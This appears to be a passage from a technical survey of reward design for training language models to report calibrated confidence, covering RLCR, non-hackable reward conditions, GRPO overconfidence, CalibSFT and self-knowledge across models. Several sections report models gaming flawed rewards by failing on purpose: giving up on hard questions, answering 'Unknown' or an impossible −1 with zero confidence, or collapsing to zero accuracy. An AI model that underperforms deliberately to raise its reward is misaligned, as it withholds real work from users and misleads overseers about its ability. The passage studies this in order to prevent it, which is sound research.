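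Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *q* that a bank will fail, and worried depositors make the true chance 0.2 + 0.6*q*. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0% reduces the chance of failure to 20%, so it is 20 points too low, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it. For yes-or-no events on which the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores whose best forecast is as close to accurate as one likes, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

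A language model influences the outcome mainly through its answer. If it states its confidence first, as CALIBER also trains models to do, it could then choose an answer that makes its own forecast come true. A model can nearly always make sure that it is wrong, but it often can't make sure that it is right. Since users want right answers anyway, the natural remedy is to reward correctness as well.

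### Why rewarding only correctness favors guessing

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess earns more on average than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade the same way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so those choices also favor models that guess.

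Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower. The researchers also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

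They propose penalizing wrong answers, as in the abstention tests described earlier, and stating the grading rule in the question. Once the prompt included the grading rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, because it could guess when wrong answers weren't penalized.

A correctness-only reward also gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly, since the reward is the same whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on HotpotQA, and it got 63% of its answers right. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as if it had always stated 100%.

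### When deliberate failure pays

Damani and colleagues propose the reward *a* − (*q* − *a*)², which is correctness minus squared error. They call training with this reward *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward ranges from 0 to 1 for a right answer and from −1 to 0 for a wrong one, depending on the confidence.

If the model states *q* = *p*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is therefore

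squared error alone: −*p*(1 − *p*),
correctness minus squared error: *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,
correctness minus twice the squared error: *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*² − *p*.

The table also includes correctness minus log loss.

| Success probability | Squared error alone | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
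| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 in every column. Under squared error alone, an honest attempt earns 0 if the answer is certain to be right and less otherwise. Deliberate failure is better when *p* is below 0.5 if the reward subtracts twice the squared error, and when *p* is below about 0.65 if it subtracts log loss. Correctness minus a single squared error is the only one of these rewards under which an honest attempt always earns more.

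Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. They also prove that, among answers where *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. The first result holds because squared error is a proper scoring rule and the reward for correctness doesn't depend on *q*.

To prove the second, they consider any proper penalty *S*(*q*, *a*) and a bonus *λ* for a right answer. As *p* rises, the expected reward with honest confidence changes at the rate

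*λ* − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)].

The bracket is the extra penalty for a right answer over a wrong one at the same confidence. For squared error it is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to keep the expected reward from falling as *p* rises. For log loss it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which has no upper limit as *p* approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough for every *p*. With log loss and a bonus of 1, the expected reward falls as *p* rises from 0 to 0.27.

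### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the average Brier score on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

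| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
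| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by at most one point. It was less good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the model's squared error was 0.21, only about a tenth lower than the 0.235 it would have got by stating 62% on every question, and its AUROC was 0.69. Damani and colleagues also fitted separate classifiers to the correctness-only model. These did about as well as RLCR on the kind of question used for training, but RLCR needs only one model.

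The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gain from RLCR varied between models. For OLMo 2 7B, ECE was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR, but for Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 after correctness-only training and 0.23 after RLCR.

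In a variant of the mathematics experiment, the model first imitated 500 analyses by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved the Brier score on mathematics to 0.14, but accuracy on the other sets fell to 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number instead. This was mostly a habit from mathematics, though it looks like deliberate failure. Accuracy returned to 50% when the prompt told the model not to give arbitrary numbers for questions unrelated to math.

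Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that the theorem rules out. When they took the correctness-only model and trained it further on squared error alone, its accuracy fell to 0, while its Brier score and ECE were also 0, the best possible values. They tested log loss with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with confidence 0. With correctness minus log loss as the reward, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was 0. With RLCR, it made real predictions, 34% of which were right, and its ECE was 0.02.

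On HotpotQA, the log-loss reward did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR. So training may not lead to collapse even when the reward gives the model an incentive to fail.

Another way to protect accuracy is to apply the squared-error reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not the answer. This kept accuracy at 62.0% with an ECE of 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

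### Which rewards prevent deliberate failure

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalize the theorem to rewards of any form. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward *non-hackable* if the model can't gain by misstating its confidence or by lowering its own chance of success. They prove that this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

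1. *p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0 for every *p*, so a tiny change from the honest confidence gains nothing.
2. As *q* rises, *f* never falls and *g* never rises.
3. *f*(0) is at least *g*(0), so at the lowest confidence a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition prevents deliberate failure. With honest confidence, the expected reward rises with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Under the second condition, this gap never shrinks as *p* rises, so if it isn't negative at 0, it isn't negative anywhere. RLCR meets the third condition with equality, because *f*(0) and *g*(0) are both 0. Doubling the squared error lowers *f*(0) to −1, and log loss lowers it to minus infinity, so both fail. A correctness-only reward meets all the conditions because they allow ties, but it doesn't reward the honest number more than any other.

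Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of questions. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they had randomly removed some paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
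| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, models trained with such rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Some users might prefer that to a guess, but a model that stops attempting hard questions during training can't learn to solve them. A developer who watches only overall accuracy might not notice, because gains on easy questions can offset the losses.

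With the doubled penalty, accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, fell to almost 0 at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, another mathematics collection, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems, where it was 32%. Failing on purpose raises the expected reward when *p* is below 0.5, so theory seems to predict more deliberate failure on those hard problems. One possible reason it didn't occur is that the 32% average may combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it nearly never solves, and it gains little or nothing by failing on either kind. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will exploit a faulty reward.

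Giving log loss a small enough weight makes it nearly safe. At a weight of about 0.19, the expected reward falls as *p* rises only when *p* is below 1 in 203, and a developer can disallow confidence that low. In the experiments, accuracy with this reward was close to the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

### Averaging over users' thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues also reached the RLCR reward, but started from the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. They drew a threshold *t* at random for each question, stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and trained Qwen3-4B on the resulting rewards. The method failed because the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold, and did so too often even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

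They then had the model always answer and state a confidence, and used a program to compare *q* with *t* and decide whether to decline. They also rescaled the payoffs so that a wrong answer always loses 1 point. Averaging these payoffs over all thresholds, as in the earlier derivation, gives exactly the RLCR reward. The weight of 1 on squared error therefore follows from treating all thresholds as equally likely, rather than being an arbitrary compromise between accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues show that other weightings of the thresholds also give non-hackable rewards. Every non-hackable reward is an average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

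Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. After correctness-only training, the model answered 36% of them correctly, with a Brier score of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.79. After training with the averaged reward, it answered 40% correctly, with a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.90. Stating 40% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24, so these confidences were much more informative than those of the RLCR model on HotpotQA. GPT-5 answered 68% of the problems correctly, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.71.

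The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, where the small model answered about 6% of the questions correctly. Its Brier score fell from 0.76 before training to 0.34 after, but stating 6% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.06.

They also found a confidence estimate that needs no special reward. *PPO*, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network called a *critic* to predict the reward of each response. If the reward is correctness, the critic learns to predict correctness by minimizing squared error. On BeyondAIME its predictions had a Brier score of 0.14, slightly better than the stated confidence, but on SimpleQA they scored 0.53, which was much worse.

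The same reward can train confidence in each step of a solution, even when only the final answer has a label. The model gives each step a confidence, and a program combines these into one number for the reward. Multiplying them works poorly because errors in one solution tend to occur together. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% confidence each, the product is 11%, which is suitably low even though each step's confidence is too high. Taking the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. With GPT-5 as the judge of each step, the AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum.

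### Rewards that penalize overconfidence more

Under RLCR, a model that misstates its confidence loses (*q* − *p*)² in expected reward, so an error of 20 points in either direction lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Other non-hackable rewards penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. If all thresholds are equally likely and the payoffs are not rescaled, the reward is the BAS score described earlier. When *p* is 0.7, stating 90% lowers the expected BAS score by 0.13, but stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. RLCR corresponds to weighting each threshold by 2(1 − *t*), which gives less weight to users who need near certainty.

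Tan and colleagues order such rewards from more lenient toward overconfidence to more lenient toward underconfidence, starting with correctness-only rewards, with RLCR in the middle and the BAS reward at the end. In theory, with every reward except correctness-only, a model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting its honest confidence. But training is imperfect, and the models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. This trend appeared in Qwen2.5-3B on all four sets of questions and in a small Gemma 4 model. The exception was a run with Qwen3-4B in which many replies broke the required format.

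A stronger penalty for overconfidence may reduce accuracy. On the hard DeepMath-103K problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 40% right with RLCR but 29% with the BAS reward, although both rewards are non-hackable. At *p* = 0.3, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.09 under RLCR and 0.05 under BAS, so BAS gives a weaker incentive to attempt hard problems. This could explain the difference, but the BAS reward did little harm on the other three sets.

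### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

A sound reward can still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts that reward. *GRPO*, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

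The division causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model states 70% in half of its responses and 90% in the other half. The reward is minus the squared error.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Reward for stating 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for stating 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 90% compared with the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
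| The same after division by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Training should move the model toward 70%, and it does so without the division. With the division, the large penalty for a confident miss counts no more than the small gain from a confident hit, so training moves the model toward 90% instead. The calculation gives the same +0.4 for any two numbers the model might choose between, so the model keeps moving toward certainty. Absolute error has the same problem.

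Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this effect with log loss as the penalty. In a simulation with 20 categories of events, each with its own hidden probability, GRPO drove the stated numbers to the lowest or highest value allowed, 1% or 99%. The ECE was 0.24 with the division by the standard deviation and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect on cells, using results from laboratory experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and another algorithm, RLOO, do not divide by the standard deviation, and both produced well-calibrated models.

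In these tests, all the responses to a question shared one outcome. When a model rates its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the difference in correctness then accounts for most of the standard deviation. The effect is probably weaker in these mixed groups, but it should remain on questions where all the sampled answers are the same. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division by the standard deviation.

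### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence a model writes, and most models write only a few values, all high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidence was also mostly high for wrong answers.

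They prove that the gradient for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes that value. If *π* is the probability of writing it, *u* is its expected reward, and *J* is the average reward over all the values the model might write, the gradient is *π*(*u* − *J*). Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 90 in 99% of its responses and 40 in the other 1%. The expected squared error is 0.49 for 90 and 0.24 for 40, so 40 is much better. But the gradient for 40 is only 0.01 × 0.2475, or about 0.0025. If the model wrote each number half the time, it would be 0.0625, or 25 times larger. A badly overconfident model therefore learns slowly from the reward.

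As Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it kept reporting only a few distinct confidence values. It had learned to change how often it gave each value so that its average confidence roughly matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy, *CalibSFT*, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between its own label and the share of the 50 that are right. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. The average target is still 70%, because 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70.

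The researchers then train the model on these responses, replacing the confidence it stated with the targets. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, they draw the same number of responses for each target value. They train the confidence on all the responses but the reasoning and answers only on the correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

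| Training of Qwen3-8B | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT alone | Mathematics | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| RLCR alone | Mathematics | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Mathematics | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| CalibSFT alone | Other | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | Other | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
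| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Other | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.232 | 0.182 |

The combination had the best AUROC, Brier score and ECE on both kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues also combined CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods, and all three measures improved each time. On the non-mathematical questions, CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61, so the combination's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from the reinforcement learning. After both stages, stated confidence on those questions was still off by an average of 18 points.

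## Whether learned self-confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions

After a model learns to judge its answers on one kind of question, it usually still gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on other kinds, but its confidence levels are often far too high or too low. Researchers have seen this pattern since 2022, and recent experiments help explain it.

### Predicting "I know" on new tasks

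Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly, before it answered. The model answered each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a new output to the model and trained the whole model with cross-entropy to predict these labels. They also tried training it to write a percentage, hoping that worked examples in the prompt would help it on new tasks, but they saw no major gain.

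On new trivia questions, the largest model was very well calibrated. The table shows its scores on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on school mathematics. For these scores, the model counts as knowing an answer if more than half of its attempts were right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
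|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The version trained on trivia alone was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't. But its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic, probably because its P(IK) values were too high or too low overall. The worst result was on guessing the last word of a passage, where the model gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage. Its score of 0.43 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%.

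Larger models ranked unfamiliar questions better than smaller ones. When the models were miscalibrated on new tasks, they were usually underconfident. On school mathematics, however, the version with broader training was overconfident, so the direction of the error also depended on the training set.

P(IK) also changed sensibly when material was added to the prompt, although the training questions came without any. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% after the researchers added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On school mathematics, P(IK) rose with a correct hint, rose less with a hint that led to a wrong answer, and fell with a hint for a different problem. P(IK) would not change in these ways if the model had only memorized which trivia topics it knew.

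In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge answers they had already given. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and sampling, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. A model trained on multiple-choice questions also did well on open-ended ones, but a probe on the unchanged activations did not.

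To find out what the models had learned, the researchers replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong option and kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. A model trained on this data did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. So these models partly learn which questions tend to produce errors and partly learn to check the answer, which is impossible for a model that states its confidence before answering.

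### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Yax and colleagues studied what models learn when they must predict their success before they answer. They used ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning.

This format let the researchers calculate two quantities exactly for each question. A model's *accuracy* on a question is the probability that it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor. If *w*ᵢ is the probability of option *i* and *M* is the number of options,

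consistency = 1 + (Σ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ) / ln *M*.

This is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to choose one of them. With 70% on one of four options and 10% on each of the others, it is 0.32. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Yax and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, from the medical exam collection MedMCQA, and from a program that generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had versions with four and ten options, making five sets. The researchers kept whole categories for testing, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication. They chose categories on which the models were about as accurate as on the training categories.

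The researchers then trained a linear probe with a sigmoid output to match the original model's accuracy, using squared error as the loss. Training also changed the network beneath the probe through *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. They trained every model five times on each of the five sets, for a total of 250 runs.

Before training, the models' written percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test categories. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. Confidence estimates improved for every model on every set.

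The results for Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics show a systematic error that the average doesn't show. The model's confidence matched its accuracy on questions where it gave the correct option a high probability, and was slightly too low at intermediate accuracy. But on many questions with accuracy near zero, its confidence was far too high, so a plot of confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence tracked output consistency more closely, in almost a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

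The pattern was reversed in arithmetic. When the same model trained on the four-option arithmetic problems, its confidence on easy multiplication had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the test questions were so similar to the training questions, which included easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication. Philosophy questions are much less like the law and physics questions in the MMLU-Pro training data.

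To test this explanation, they evaluated every trained model on all five sets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
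| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed consistency on other subjects, so they had not learned to judge their accuracy in general. Models trained on the other subjects also followed consistency when tested on arithmetic, so accuracy on arithmetic is not always easy to predict.

Yax and colleagues also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. They used an *embedding model*, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and calculated each test question's average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more the models' average confidence resembled consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.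 Some of that may reflect differences between whole subjects, since the arithmetic questions are all close to one another.

The model's confidence first began to follow the consistency of its answers, on both training and test questions. With more training on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, its confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The later improvement therefore looks like the model memorized how well it does on particular questions.

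The probe read the network's final activations, from which the model also computes the probabilities of its options, so this placement alone might have made confidence appear to follow consistency. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiments with the probe in the middle of the network, and the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, but on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy much more closely than it followed consistency. So information about consistency is available well before the final layer, while predicting accuracy on familiar questions seems to need later layers.

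The researchers compared written percentages with the output of a probe, so the rise in correlation from 0.04 to 0.73 is not purely an effect of training. The untrained models may already have had useful information in their activations that their written percentages did not reflect. Xi and colleagues got much better confidence estimates from a probe on an unchanged model than from the numbers it wrote. A correlation of 0.73 also does not show good calibration, since halving every confidence would leave it the same. The models were small, and they couldn't use reasoning to catch a mistake.

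### When a repeated mistake looks like knowledge

Suppose a model is asked which metal conducts electricity best. It puts 95% on copper and splits the rest evenly between silver, gold and aluminum. The correct answer is silver, so the model's accuracy on this question is less than 2%. When asked which planet is the largest, the model puts 95% on Jupiter and splits the rest evenly between three other options, so its accuracy is 95%. Its output consistency is 0.82 on both questions.

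A predictor fitted by squared error that can't distinguish these two questions gives both the average accuracy over all questions that look like them. If the model's favorite option is right on 80% of those questions, the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or about 76%. The scoring rule has worked correctly, because 76% is right for the group. But the user sees 76% beside "copper", and asking again won't help, because the model will choose copper 19 times out of 20.

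This explains the U-shaped plots, since questions with accuracy near zero get the same high confidence as those with accuracy near 100%. It probably also explains why Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the medical questions never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. Only evidence that the model prefers a wrong option would justify a lower confidence, and low consistency shows only that the model has no strong preference.

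Such mistakes don't seem to become less common in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as the models got larger, while the number of other errors fell sharply. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

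They then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Both probes were trained on trivia questions.

| Method | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

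Agreement does not help detect self-consistent errors. A probe can detect some of them, with a score of 0.73, at least when it can read the answer as well as the question. This makes Yax and colleagues' suggestion that a model may be unable to detect such errors from internal information alone too pessimistic. A second model helps considerably, because models rarely share these mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

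### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Xiao and colleagues found that a model judging finished answers predicted its own success no better than another model could, although output consistency is a property of the model and might have given it an advantage. They also trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict success from the question alone, so that a stronger model couldn't gain by checking the answer. The table gives the AUROC.

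| Predictor | Qwen's success | Llama's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting either model, so self-knowledge can't be the main factor. In another test, five smaller models judged their own and one another's answers without training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and its lowest AUROC, 0.79, was on its own answers. It scored 0.84 on Mistral 7B's answers, compared with Mistral's own 0.63.

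If models have little special knowledge of their own correctness, it makes sense to train one predictor on the results of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models and called the result a *generalized correctness model*. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on Llama's answers. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness slightly better than a dedicated predictor did, even though its training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini.

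This predictor generalized less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, it matched the AUROC of a predictor trained on that dataset (0.90), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Recalibrating its output with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 0.031. As with P(IK), its ranking carried over to unfamiliar questions, but its confidence scores needed correction.

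*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its reply if a user asked it to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would reply "Togo", the right prediction is "o". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, trained other models on the same examples, and then tested them all on new kinds of tasks.

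Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

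Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. They suggest that a model works out what it would reply and then identifies the property it was asked about. This explanation fits their finding that models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

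These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, because predicting a model's behavior is different from predicting whether its answers are correct. A model could predict with certainty that its answer to the question about metals would begin with "c" without having any information that its answer, copper, is wrong. To predict correctness, it also needs some information about the world, and a stronger model may have more.

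Still, a model that can predict its own answers should also be able to predict, to some extent, how consistent they are. Consistency helps predict correctness, so a small advantage in predicting its own correctness would not be surprising. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that ordinary tests hide this advantage because models tend to succeed on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on one model's activations can therefore predict another model's success by predicting whether the first model will succeed.

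They fitted probes to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only the activations for the question. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over a probe on another model's activations. When they kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on the model's own activations was better in every comparison on factual questions. In a later test that added a model with 32 billion parameters, its advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two sets of factual questions. They found no advantage on mathematics questions.

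The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew toward the later ones. This suggests that the advantage comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree probably exaggerates the advantage of using the target model's own activations. On those questions, the other model succeeds exactly when the target model fails, so any information in its activations about its own success is misleading about the target's. The test is good evidence that private information exists, but results on the full test sets are a better measure of how much it helps in practice.

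Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect with two models that differed only in their training text. On TriviaQA questions that only one of the two could answer, each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

Newer evidence on behavior is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their own behavior and that of other models. A model's answers fit its own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior (0.27 versus 0.25). The average of other models' answers predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 versus 0.24), though averaging also removes noise in a single model's answers.

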